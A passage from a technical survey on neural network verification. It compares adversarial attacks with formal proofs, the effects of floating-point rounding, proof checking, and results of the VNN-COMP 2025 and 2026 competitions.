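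The network has one input for each variable, one hidden neuron for each clause and two more for each variable. A formula with 100 variables and 500 clauses therefore becomes a network with 100 inputs and 700 hidden neurons. The first output reaches 1 when the inputs satisfy the formula. The second output serves to rule out inputs between 0 and 1, which it can do by summing Sälzer and Lange's expression over all inputs, with the sign reversed so that values between 0 and 1 make the total positive. A counterexample must bring the first output to at least 1 and the second to at most 0, so it must assign true or false to each variable and satisfy the formula.

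This problem is very hard for a heuristic. The counterexamples are single points at the corners of the region, so a random sample has almost no chance of hitting one. Following the slope of the second output moves each input towards the nearer of 0 and 1, whether or not that value helps to satisfy the formula. A search that tries only corners does better on small formulas. A random assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so it satisfies 20 clauses about 7% of the time, but 100 clauses only about once in 630,000 tries.

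Half of the formulas have no solution, so the benchmark also detects tools that wrongly answer SAT. A tool that always answered SAT would be right on every planted case in SoundnessBench but on only half of these formulas.

Scoring in 2025 did not yet use the known answers, although Kaulen and colleagues planned to look into doing so. Without them, a wrong UNSAT answer can be counted as correct if every tool misses the counterexample.

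### Networks that are robust by construction

In 2026, Troxell and colleagues built the opposite kind of problem, with 225 regions meant to contain no adversarial input. These problems test whether a tool can prove that no adversarial input exists and whether it falsely reports one.

One of their constructions uses pairs of neurons. In a simple version, the original input is x = 0 and the region runs from −1 to 1. One neuron's sum is 0.1 + x and the other's is 0.1 − x, so each sum can be anything from −0.9 to 1.1 and both neurons are unstable. But the two sums always add up to 0.2, so at least one of them is 0.1 or more. If the correct class's score is the larger of the two ReLU outputs and the other class's score is always zero, the margin never falls below 0.1. A verifier that calculates limits for each neuron separately can't prove this, because its limits allow both outputs to be zero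 at once.

Troxell and colleagues used up to 128 such pairs in a network. With ten minutes per problem, PyRAT proved all 14 of the problems tested, α,β-CROWN 13, NeuralSAT six and Marabou two.

A second construction makes even a huge network easy to verify. Its first layers map every input in the region to the same point, so the network has only one possible output there, however large the remaining layers are. All four of these verifiers proved all five such problems, in about four to six seconds on average.

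A third uses a mixed-integer solver to find the exact distance to the nearest adversarial input, then sets the region's size just below that distance, for example at 99.9% of it. Some tools wrongly reported adversarial inputs here. Over all 225 problems, Marabou returned SAT five times, NeuralSAT twice and nnenum once, while α,β-CROWN and PyRAT never did. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances, which matter most when the margin is very close to zero.

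Some of the "known" answers are less certain than others. For 22 of the problems, which use polynomials in place of ReLUs, Troxell and colleagues ran a heuristic, gradient-based search of the region from 50 random starting points and kept the problem if the search found no change of class. These answers are probably right, but they lack the mathematical proof that most of the others have.

### Do planted cases resemble trained networks?

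Zhou and colleagues compare their benchmark to fuzzing, which also exposes faults with simple artificial inputs. This is a good argument for testing software with planted cases, because an unrealistic network can still expose a real fault in a verifier. It doesn't help estimate how often an attack misses adversarial inputs on a real network.

SoundnessBench probably makes attacks look worse than they are on ordinarily trained networks. Its data are random, its networks have at most 75 inputs, and hiding the counterexamples took deliberate effort. In a test on four settings of one architecture, training without the memory of earlier attacks left no hidden counterexamples. Ordinary training therefore seems unlikely to hide counterexamples this well very often. But attacks do have this weakness to some degree, since PGD also missed adversarial inputs near the edge of the region in Tjeng and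 colleagues' networks, where nobody had hidden them.

SAT ReLU uses hand-built logic puzzles and is further from practice, so a poor result there is weak evidence of how a search would do on an image classifier.

Troxell and colleagues calculated the same measures of difficulty for their own constructed problems and for two benchmarks of trained networks. One measure, how much a simple bounding method underestimates the margin, was several orders of magnitude larger on the last 16 problems of an MNIST benchmark than on any of the constructed problems. The constructed problems therefore don't cover everything that makes trained networks hard to verify, and a verifier that does well on them may still fail on a trained network.

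## What a proof and a failed search are each worth

An UNSAT answer proves that no input in the perturbation region is adversarial. Replacing the solver with a heuristic gives up this guarantee. A failed search supports at most a statistical statement about the region, and only if the search chose its inputs in a suitable way.

### The rule of three

Suppose a program draws n inputs uniformly at random from the region, independently of each other, and the network classifies all of them correctly. Let p be the share of the region that is adversarial. One draw misses that share with probability 1 − p, so all n miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the value of p at which this would happen only 5% of the time, we solve

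(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 misses, we can put the adversarial share below 0.3% with 95% confidence, because a larger share would produce 1,000 misses in a row less than 5% of the time.

A bound of 0.3% doesn't rule out an attack. In the earlier network where one input in 1,000 was adversarial, 1,000 samples would miss every adversarial input about 37% of the time. The bound would then be correct, because the true rate is 0.1%, but the region would still contain adversarial inputs. Three million misses would lower the bound to one in a million, but no number of samples would lower it to zero.

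A region can also be very easy to attack when only a tiny share of it is adversarial. In the earlier linear classifier with 784 pixels, every weight is 0.1 or −0.1 and each pixel may move by up to 0.05. If the margin is 2, FGSM succeeds in one step, because it lowers the margin by 3.92. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sum of independent random numbers strays far from its average, shows that less than one part in 10⁴⁴ of the region is adversarial. The adversarial share is therefore a reasonable measure of the risk from random noise but a poor measure of the risk from an attacker.

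### Why failed gradient runs prove less

A PGD run of 100 steps tries 100 inputs, but each depends on the one before, so they aren't 100 independent samples. Only the random starting points count as independent samples, and only if the attack checks the network's answer there. Twenty restarts of 100 steps try 2,000 inputs but provide 20 usable samples, which put the share of adversarial inputs below about 14%. A search that always starts from the original image, or that moves only between corners as DeepSearch does, gives no such bound.

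After 1,000 failed restarts, we can be 95% confident that the same attack would succeed from less than 0.3% of starting points. An adversarial input can still exist, because 1,000 restarts had also failed to find any of the hidden counterexamples in SoundnessBench.

The rule also applies across images. If an attack fails on all 300 images drawn at random from some source, it would probably succeed on fewer than 1% of all images from that source. But this estimate applies only to that attack, and Croce and Hein's tests of published defences showed that a different attack can find many more adversarial inputs.

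### Guarantees in between

Probabilistic verifiers offer more than a failed attack and less than a proof. The simplest kind estimates the share of bad inputs from random samples, some of which may be hits. For the estimate to be within ε of the true share with probability at least 1 − δ, Hoeffding's inequality requires

n ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this to networks with memory, to estimate the share of their internal states that lead to unwanted behaviour. For an error of at most 0.3 percentage points with 95% confidence, the formula gives about 205,000 samples. The rule of three needs only 1,000 samples for a bound of the same size, but it applies only when none of them leads to unwanted behaviour.

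Sampling can also help a verifier whose bounds are too loose for a proof. The method in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses narrower limits on each neuron's sum, estimated from random samples. The result then holds for at least a fraction R of the region, with confidence ψ. For m neurons, the number of samples per neuron must be at least

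ln(1 − ψ^(1/m)) ÷ ln(1 − (1 − R)/m)

With one neuron, R = 99% and ψ = 95%, this gives 299 samples, in line with the rule of three. With 300 neurons it gives about 260,000, because each neuron gets only a share of the permitted error.

A third approach gives a guaranteed range for the probability that the output is safe. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses samples near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs to divide the input space into pieces, then looks for pieces that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe. Suppose a verifier has proved that, in the first one-input network, every x from 0.05 to 0.8 is safe and every x from 0.9 to 1 is adversarial. If x is uniformly distributed, the probability of a safe output must be between 75% and 90%. The true figure is 81.7%, and proofs for smaller pieces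 would narrow the range.

All of these guarantees assume that the inputs follow a known distribution. An engineer may be able to measure the distribution of sensor noise, but an attacker can choose a failing input even if only one in a million fails.

### A proof covers a model of the network

Proofs have limits too. A proof for changes of up to 0.05 per pixel doesn't cover changes of 0.06, and DeepCheck's UNSAT answers covered only one activation pattern. Proofs also usually assume that the network calculates with exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds after each operation.

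Because of rounding, the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 when worked from left to right, because the format can't represent 16,777,217. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Computers and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different scores on each.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that these differences can defeat a proof. They tested Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer verifier on an MNIST network and a CIFAR-10 network, using 32 images for each. They adjusted each image's brightness until the verifier could only just prove it robust, then searched the supposedly safe region for adversarial inputs. Across five common ways of running the networks, they succeeded in 82 of 320 cases,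 with at least one success for each way. The one with the largest rounding errors, a fast shortcut for convolutions, accounted for 32 of the 82.

The images were borderline by design, so the experiment doesn't measure how often proofs fail on ordinary images. A looser verifier, CROWN, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the adjusted ones. Its loose bounds acted as a safety margin against rounding, but not a dependable one, because Jia and Rinard also built a network for which CROWN's proof was false.

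Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, in *No Soundness in the Real World*, studied what an attacker can do who supplies the network. They built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only at a certain numerical precision or with a certain order of additions. One had 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. They tested ten configurations of eight verifiers, and all ten missed hidden behaviour that depended on precision. In three further networks, the trigger was the order of additions. Every configuration detected the first, four detected the second and none detected the third. (The third network's hidden behaviour didn't appear in any of the eight deployments that Szász and colleagues tried, although other deployments could trigger it.)

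A heuristic search has an advantage here because it can run the deployed network itself, so any adversarial input it finds that way is real on that machine. A failed search still doesn't prove that no adversarial input exists, and it could easily miss behaviour that a different machine would trigger.

### How much rounding matters on ordinary networks

False proofs exist for sabotaged networks and borderline images, but users whose networks have not been sabotaged need to know how likely false proofs are. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested this for a fast kind of certifier, which calculates a limit on how much the margin can change per unit of distance. If the limit is 10 and the margin is 4, a change of distance 0.3 can lower the margin by at most 3, so the image is robust to changes of that size. The version Murray tested had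 been formally verified, but only for networks that calculate with real numbers.

A PGD search on three unaltered image networks found no false certificate for any test image at the usual distances. This failed search doesn't rule them out, but the rounding errors were tiny and most images had margin to spare. Murray did find false certificates at distances of about two millionths or less. When he altered the networks' weights to enlarge the rounding errors, false certificates also appeared at the usual distances, for at least 24 of 9,549 certified MNIST images and 7.9% of the certified CIFAR-10 images. These changes reduced the networks' accuracy by less than two percentage points, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably not have revealed the tampering.

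The danger therefore depends heavily on who supplied the network. These results are less reassuring about exact verifiers, which can prove an image robust even when its lowest margin in the region is barely above zero.

### Allowing for rounding

One remedy is to calculate how far rounding could move the scores and require the margin to exceed that as well. Murray built a certifier that does this. The table gives the share of test images it certified for four of the six networks, in 32-bit arithmetic. The last column gives the share when measurements from a more precise run of the network are used to tighten the allowance for rounding.

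| Network | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| EMNIST, 47 characters | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

Allowing for rounding error only slightly reduced the share of images proved robust, except on CIFAR-10, and each image took only milliseconds. The allowance had no effect in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic the certifier could not prove any image robust. The reduction was much larger for ERAN, an older verifier. Even with a lenient allowance, the share of images that the 47-character network classified correctly and ERAN proved robust fell from 54.5% to 0.7%.

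Most leading verifiers do not account for rounding in the deployed network. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Marabou and nnenum among those that assume real arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. PyRAT guards against rounding errors in its own calculations, which is a separate problem from rounding in the network.

Jia and Rinard warn that proving robustness for changes of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999 guarantees nothing, because numerical error can be much larger than that margin on some networks. They also discuss exact solvers, which would probably be too slow and would need a network that runs in exact arithmetic. Another option is a quantised network, which restricts its values to multiples of a fixed step. If the errors are always smaller than half a step, rounding to the nearest multiple removes them, so the verifier and the deployed network agree exactly.

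A verifier can also follow the deployed program's calculations in the same order. This requires knowing the order, and according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, the standard file formats for networks don't record enough detail. The order must also stay the same from run to run. *TAO* (2025) notes that enforcing a fixed order slows the program considerably and takes considerable engineering work.

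### Counterexamples that work on one machine

SAT answers have the same weakness, but it is easier to expose. In the 2025 competition, the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, which they had not seen in earlier years. Kaulen and colleagues therefore report the results twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that miss a violation by up to a millionth.

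The tolerance swapped fifth and sixth place. It also raised the number of answers counted as wrong, from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT and from 55 to 437 for SobolBox, probably because accepting more counterexamples made some UNSAT answers wrong. α,β-CROWN had no wrong answers with or without the tolerance.

Since 2026, the competition has used a single software environment to decide which counterexamples count for scoring. Results may differ on a user's own hardware, which the user can check by running the counterexample there. A counterexample with a margin well below zero is likely to work on most machines.

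### Comparing verifiers that disagree

Programming bugs can also produce wrong answers, and running several verifiers on the same query exposes some of them. If one verifier returns SAT and another returns UNSAT, running the network on the supposed counterexample shows which tool is at fault, as in the competition. If the counterexample fails, the region may still contain a different one.

Finding the fault in the program is harder, because the network that triggered it may have thousands of neurons. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) automated part of this work for four verifiers suspected of errors in the 2021 competition. It repeatedly simplifies the network, for example by fixing a layer's ReLUs in the states they take on the counterexample and then merging layers. It keeps each simplification only if the faulty verifier still gives a wrong answer or disagrees with a second verifier.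 This shrank the networks by 96.8% on average.

Agreement between verifiers is weaker evidence than it looks, because two tools can miss the same counterexample, and two tools that assume real arithmetic can both be wrong about a deployed network.

### Checking the proof

A verifier can supply a proof of an UNSAT answer. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes such a proof as a tree of cases, with a short calculation at the end of each branch showing that the case is impossible.

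The first one-input network has no adversarial input between 0.1 and 0.8, and a proof needs three cases:

- If the high neuron is active, the low one must be inactive and the margin is 3.4 − 4x. A negative margin requires 4x > 3.4, but x ≤ 0.8 gives 4x ≤ 3.2.
- If only the low neuron is active, the margin is 6x − 0.2. A negative margin requires 6x < 0.2, but x ≥ 0.1 gives 6x ≥ 0.6.
- If neither is active, the margin is 1.

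The verifier has to find the cases and the multipliers (here 4 and 6), while the checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility and that the arithmetic produces a contradiction in each one. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a case is impossible.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced proofs of this kind for Marabou. If rounding causes the verifier to return a wrong UNSAT answer, the proof check fails and the user gets a warning. The check can also fail when the answer is right but the proof is flawed. An SMT solver with exact arithmetic can then redo the failed case. Such a solver is slow, but it suits this task because it has only one branch to examine.

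Proofs that no adversarial input exists can be enormous. A SAT answer always has short evidence, but if every UNSAT answer did too, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most theorists believe is false. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* removes unnecessary steps, which makes the proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cuts checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification takes 7% to 20% longer.

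The gain in trust comes from the checker's small size. In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025), Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer describe a checker with 800 lines of code, compared with about 20,000 for leading verifiers. It accepts proofs from different verifiers in a common format, and they tested it on 400 problems with 16 networks of up to several thousand neurons. However, it relies on Gurobi to determine whether the conditions in each case have a solution, so a fault in Gurobi could still let a false proof through.

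Proof checkers can have faults too. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports faults in three checkers for other kinds of problem and in five solvers, four of which, including Z3, gave wrong UNSAT answers. Even a faultless checker confirms only what the proof states, so a proof about a model in real arithmetic does not cover differences between that model and the deployed network.

### Choosing the kind of answer

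A counterexample is enough for testing and retraining, and it hardly matters how the tester found it. It is best to search with the software that will run the network once it is deployed.

Estimating robustness takes both methods, because attacks give an upper limit on the share of robust images and proofs give a lower limit. On Murray's CIFAR-10 network, attacks succeeded on 33.4% of the test images, so at most 66.6% were robust. Ignoring rounding, the certifier proved that 46.1% of the images were robust, which left about a fifth undecided. With the best allowance for rounding, it proved 33.0% robust and left a third undecided. A study that reports only accuracy under attack gives the upper limit, and the true share of robust images could be much lower.

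*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) considers probabilistic guarantees more feasible for systems that face random disturbances and are too complex for a full proof. But it warns that these guarantees are hard to combine with conventional guarantees for the rest of the software.

Certifying a network against an attacker requires an UNSAT answer for the whole region, preferably with a checked proof and an allowance for rounding errors. Jia and Rinard recommend that verifiers also state which ways of running the network their results cover. After certification, switching to a faster convolution routine or a lower precision that the results don't cover could invalidate the proof, even if the weights stay the same.

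## Tools that combine the two, and what competitions show

Most current verifiers first run a brief attack to look for a counterexample, and attempt a proof only if they find none. They then usually calculate bounds on the margin over the whole region, and split the problem into cases only if the bounds don't settle it. This order saves time because the attack or the initial bounds settle many problems.

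### Bounds first, cases later

The first one-input network, with margin 1 − 4·ReLU(x − 0.6) − 6·ReLU(0.2 − x), has no adversarial input between 0.1 and 0.8. Any attack on that region fails, so a verifier is needed to prove that the region contains no adversarial input.

The crudest bound treats each neuron separately. The high neuron's output is at most 0.2 and the low neuron's is at most 0.1. If both reached their maximums at once, the margin would be 1 − 0.8 − 0.6 = −0.4. No single x produces both maximums, but this bound can't rule that out, so the verifier would have to split the problem into two cases, one with the high neuron active and one with it inactive.

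A linear bound avoids the split because it keeps track of x. The high neuron's output rises from 0 at x = 0.1 to 0.2 at x = 0.8, and it never goes above the straight line between those two points, which is (2/7)(x − 0.1). The low neuron's output stays below (1/7)(0.8 − x) in the same way. Putting both lines into the margin gives

m ≥ 1 − (2x + 4)/7

The right-hand side is lowest at x = 0.8, where it is 0.2. The margin is therefore positive everywhere in the region, and the verifier can stop without examining any cases.

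### α,β-CROWN

α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, calculates linear bounds like these for large networks and won VNN-COMP in both 2025 and 2026. The two Greek letters stand for two ways of tightening the bounds.

α is the slope of the line that the program draws below a ReLU. Take a network with margin ReLU(0.1 + x) + ReLU(0.1 − x) − 0.05, where x runs from −1 to 1. For a neuron with sum s, any line αs with α between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU. With α = 0 for both neurons, the bound on the margin is −0.05, which proves nothing. With α = 1 for both, the x's cancel and the bound is 0.15. α,β-CROWN looks for good slopes by following gradients, much as PGD looks for adversarial inputs. But every slope in the permitted range gives a valid bound, so a poor search can only make the bound looser, not wrong.

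β brings in what the program knows after a split. Suppose that in the case where a neuron with sum x − 0.6 is inactive, the best bound so far is m ≥ 0.8 − x. If x can go up to 1, this bound falls to −0.2. In this case, however, x − 0.6 is never positive, so adding β(x − 0.6) to the right-hand side can't raise it and the inequality still holds. With β = 1, the right-hand side becomes 0.2 for every x.

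These calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, so a graphics card can work on many cases at once. The number of cases still depends heavily on which neurons or inputs the program chooses to split on. In 2025 the team added a step that removes parts of a case already shown to be safe. The team writes in Kaulen and colleagues' report that this more than halved the running time on problems about the stability of neural controllers.

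### NeuralSAT

NeuralSAT keeps the SMT solver's routine of guessing, learning and backtracking but replaces the part that checks each guess. As *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes it, the program guesses whether a neuron is active and works out which other neurons this settles. It then uses linear programming and quickly computed bounds to test whether the guesses so far still allow a counterexample. If they don't, it records which guesses conflict.

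One such record can save a lot of work. Suppose the bounds show that the margin stays positive whenever neurons 3 and 8 are both inactive. NeuralSAT then skips every later case in which both are inactive. If 20 other neurons are unstable, this rules out 2²⁰ combinations, about a million. Plain branch and bound might reach the same dead end repeatedly in different parts of its search.

*A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023) introduced the program and argues that it inherits soundness and completeness from the SMT method. The paper also notes that the recorded conflicts already contain most of the information needed for a checkable proof.

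### NNV

NNV, from Vanderbilt University, follows a fixed sequence:

1. It runs the network on a set number of sample inputs and returns SAT if one of them is a counterexample.
2. If none is, it calculates a loose enclosure of all the outputs the region can produce, and returns UNSAT if the enclosure contains no violation.
3. If the enclosure is too loose, it calculates a tighter one.
4. If that fails too, it calculates the exact set of outputs where this is feasible, and continues until it has an answer or runs out of time.

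For networks too large for this, NNV has a statistical method. The method's UNSAT results carry only a probabilistic guarantee, but the competition scores them as proofs.

The running times in Ladner and colleagues' report on the 2026 competition reflect this order. On the ACAS Xu networks, NNV found nearly all its counterexamples in 7 to 8 seconds, while its proofs took at least 17 seconds. NeuralSAT found most of its counterexamples in under a quarter of a second, while its proofs took more than 11 seconds. Two of its counterexamples took about 17 seconds, probably because its first attack had missed them.

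### Hybrids that look for attacks

Some combinations use the machinery of proof to find counterexamples sooner.

One approach is to simplify the network before searching it, as Chauhan and colleagues' program does. If the region in the two-neuron example runs from 0.4 to 1, the low neuron is inactive throughout, so a program can delete it without changing the network's output in that region, then search the one-neuron network. A rougher simplification can produce inputs that fool only the simplified network, so the program has to run each candidate on the original.

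Another is to try the most likely wrong class first. For a network with ten classes, a robustness query is nine queries, one for each wrong class. If the network scores an image 4.0 for "7", 3.5 for "1" and below zero for everything else, a counterexample is most likely to be classified as "1". Finding one makes the other eight searches unnecessary. The order doesn't help with a proof, which has to cover all nine classes. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, draws on this idea, which its developers call eager falsification.

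Branch and bound can also serve as an attack, because the point where a bound is lowest is a good candidate to try. On the earlier network with margin m = 1 − 4·ReLU(x − 0.749), a gradient search that starts at x = 0.5 fails because the slope there is zero. A linear bound over the whole region gives m ≥ 1 − 1.004x, which is lowest at x = 1. Running the network there gives a margin of −0.004, so x = 1 is adversarial. When a candidate fails, the program can split the region and search the part with the lowest bound first. If it skips the less promising parts, it becomes a heuristic and can no longer prove robustness. ACT draws on several earlier studies of the order in which to explore the cases.

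CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, repeatedly shrinks an enclosure around the inputs that could still be unsafe, so both the attack and the proof have less to cover. Agate, a new tool by David Shriver, runs an attack and a simple verifier in parallel, as the DNNF study advised.

### The competition's rules and rankings

The VNN-COMP organisers run every tool themselves on rented machines. Each team chooses one of three equally priced types, one with 64 processor cores and no graphics card, and two with fewer cores and a graphics card. A proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and an "unknown" or a timeout scores zero. There is no bonus for speed. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only if the guess is right more than 15 times out of 16, or if nobody can show it is wrong.

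The organisers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, so a benchmark of 12 problems counts as much as one of 1,080. The table gives the results for the regular track, which had 16 benchmarks in 2025 and 24 in 2026. The last three columns are for 2026.

| Tool | Score 2025 (of 1,600) | Score 2026 (of 2,400) | Counterexamples | Proofs | Counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
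| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | 2,278.6 | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 | 1,093 | 1,586 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 | 998 | 1,639 | 94 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,149.5 | 963 | 1,028 | 0 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,055.5 | 898 | 878 | 1 |
| Bright | – | 1,000.5 | 1,022 | 1,026 | 0 |
| n2v | – | 984.5 | 1,045 | 632 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | – | 665.3 | 1,007 | 544 | 14 |
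| ACT | – | 650.3 | 759 | 799 | 10 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 489.3 | 695 | 683 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 450.8 | 355 | 204 | 2 |
| Agate | – | 0 | 0 | 254 | 955 |

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, in two months, with Claude Code doing most of the work, mostly using Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines several known methods with its own solver for splitting, which runs on a graphics card. None of its answers counted as wrong.

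The penalty for wrong answers can change the rankings. Of NeuralSAT's 94 wrong answers, 86 were on one benchmark, safeNLP, where it scored zero despite 963 right answers. It would have finished third if it had returned "unknown" in those 94 cases instead. Agate finished last, but this is little evidence of how well its search works, because a late bug corrupted the counterexamples it reported.

Here are the counterexamples six of the tools found in 2026 on the benchmarks with the most counterexamples. A dash means the tool has no listed result.

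| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | NNV | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentences) | 662 | 662 | 660 | 573 | 645 | 662 |
| CORA (images) | 127 | 127 | 126 | 127 | 104 | 126 |
| SAT ReLU | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 34 |
| ACAS Xu | 47 | 47 | 47 | 44 | 47 | 38 |
| SoundnessBench | 45 | 39 | 7 | 13 | – | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 38 | 39 | 35 | 36 | 10 | 35 |
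| Traffic signs | 36 | 22 | 1 | – | – | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 33 | 33 | 31 | 33 | 12 | 33 |
| Malware images | 29 | 27 | 28 | 29 | 17 | 29 |
| ReLUSplitter | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 6 | 24 |

safeNLP supplies more than half of α,β-CROWN's counterexamples, so a tool's total depends mostly on how it does there. The traffic-sign networks separate the tools most sharply. They use a function that outputs only +1 or −1, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere, which is probably why an ordinary gradient attack gets nowhere.

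### What each step contributes

SuperSimple's results can be used to estimate how many problems the steps that need little computation can solve by themselves. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered it as a baseline. It runs PGD, then calculates linear bounds, and returns "unknown" if neither gives an answer. It never splits a problem into cases, and it ran on the machine without a graphics card.

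SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, or 85% of α,β-CROWN's total, but only 544 proofs, or 27%. The 85% probably understates PGD's performance. SuperSimple has no listed result on eight benchmarks where α,β-CROWN found 95 counterexamples, and another 61 of the difference comes from two artificial tests, SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU. On the remaining benchmarks, SuperSimple found 973 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 992. Without safeNLP, the figures are 311 and 330. So on trained networks that both tools could handle, everything beyond a simple PGD attack added about 6% to the number of counterexamples, or about 2% if safeNLP is included.

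Splitting matters far more for proofs, though how much varies with the benchmark. On the malware images, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121, so bounds were nearly always enough without splitting. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN proved 54 and 139 properties respectively on ACAS Xu, and 161 and 418 on safeNLP.

The ReLUSplitter benchmark shows why attacks and proofs respond differently to the same network. It uses networks rewritten to have more unstable neurons while computing exactly the same function. α,β-CROWN still proved 96 properties there, against 28 for SuperSimple. Each found 24 counterexamples, since an attack searches the function itself, which the rewriting leaves unchanged.

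How a tool attacks matters as well. NNV looks for counterexamples by sampling, while n2v, its successor from the same group, uses PGD.

| Benchmark | Input numbers | NNV (sampling) | n2v (PGD) | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 47 | 38 | 47 |
| safeNLP | 30 | 645 | 644 | 662 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 12 | 32 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 10 | 35 | 38 |

Sampling found more counterexamples than PGD on networks with five inputs, while PGD found about three times as many as sampling on networks with thousands. The two programs differ in other ways, but SuperSimple's PGD also found 38 of the 47 on ACAS Xu, which suggests that the shortfall there comes from PGD rather than n2v. Running both kinds of search takes little compute, and they evidently miss different counterexamples.

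### SobolBox, a sampler among verifiers

SobolBox, by Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, finished last of seven tools in the 2025 competition. It treats the network as a black box. It first tests points from a Sobol sequence, which cover a region more evenly than random points do. If none is a counterexample, it searches around the points with the most extreme outputs for even more extreme outputs.

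SobolBox also returns UNSAT, which a pure falsifier never does. It uses Z3 to check whether the range of outputs from its samples allows a violation. This check is exact, but the range may be too narrow if the samples miss the adversarial inputs, as a coarse grid did in the two-neuron network. Das describes the UNSAT results as high-confidence but unsound.

In 2025 SobolBox found 317 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 1,082, but SobolBox entered only nine of the 16 benchmarks. For a fairer comparison, the table covers only the eight of those nine that had counterexamples.

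| Benchmark | SobolBox 2025 | α,β-CROWN 2025 | SobolBox 2026 | α,β-CROWN 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 43 | 47 | 42 | 47 |
| Safety certificates for control | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Image generators | 10 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| Aircraft maintenance | 15 | 23 | 17 | 17 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17 | 17 | 12 | 12 |
| safeNLP | 215 | 647 | 203 | 662 |
| SAT ReLU | 10 | 50 | 49 | 50 |

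In 2025, SobolBox found 92 of the 106 outside the last two rows, or 87%, without using gradients or a graphics card. Most of these problems have few inputs. The maintenance networks have 400 to 800 inputs, but their robustness properties allow only 2 to 16 of them to change.

The number of counterexamples SobolBox found on the SAT ReLU benchmark rose from 10 to 49 in a year. The new version has a mode that rounds samples to 0 or 1 for problems whose inputs take only those values. The counterexamples in this benchmark lie only at such points, so rounding helped more than a longer search could have.

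safeNLP is the clear failure. SobolBox found less than a third of the counterexamples there in both years, while SuperSimple's PGD found as many as the winner. With 30 inputs, gradients seem to help a great deal. Time may also have played a part, because safeNLP allows 20 seconds per problem and SobolBox's full search took over a minute on ACAS Xu.

SobolBox's UNSAT answers are much less reliable than its counterexamples. In 2025 the organisers first accepted 795 of its UNSAT answers on safeNLP, a benchmark of 1,080 problems. They also accepted 647 counterexamples from α,β-CROWN, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least 362 problems. When the organisers allowed counterexamples to miss a violation by up to a millionth, 382 of the 795 were counted as wrong. In 2026 SobolBox returned no UNSAT answers on safeNLP, but on the image generators two wrong answers cancelled out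 19 right ones and left it with a score of zero.

### Which problems get into a benchmark

Benchmark makers often remove easy problems so that the remaining ones reveal differences between the tools. This makes sense for comparing verifiers, but it hides how often an attack using little compute would have been enough.

Suppose 400 of 1,000 images are attackable and PGD succeeds on 390 of them. If the benchmark's maker removes those 390, 610 images remain, of which 10 are attackable. PGD's success rate on attackable images falls from 97.5% to zero.

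To build the competition's vision-transformer benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team removed every image on which PGD succeeded within 1,000 restarts of 100 steps, as well as the images that simple linear bounds could prove robust. No tool found a counterexample among the 200 remaining problems in either year. The power-grid benchmark is similar, because its makers adjusted the size of the perturbation until simple PGD failed. α,β-CROWN found six counterexamples there in 2026, SobolBox found three and SuperSimple none.

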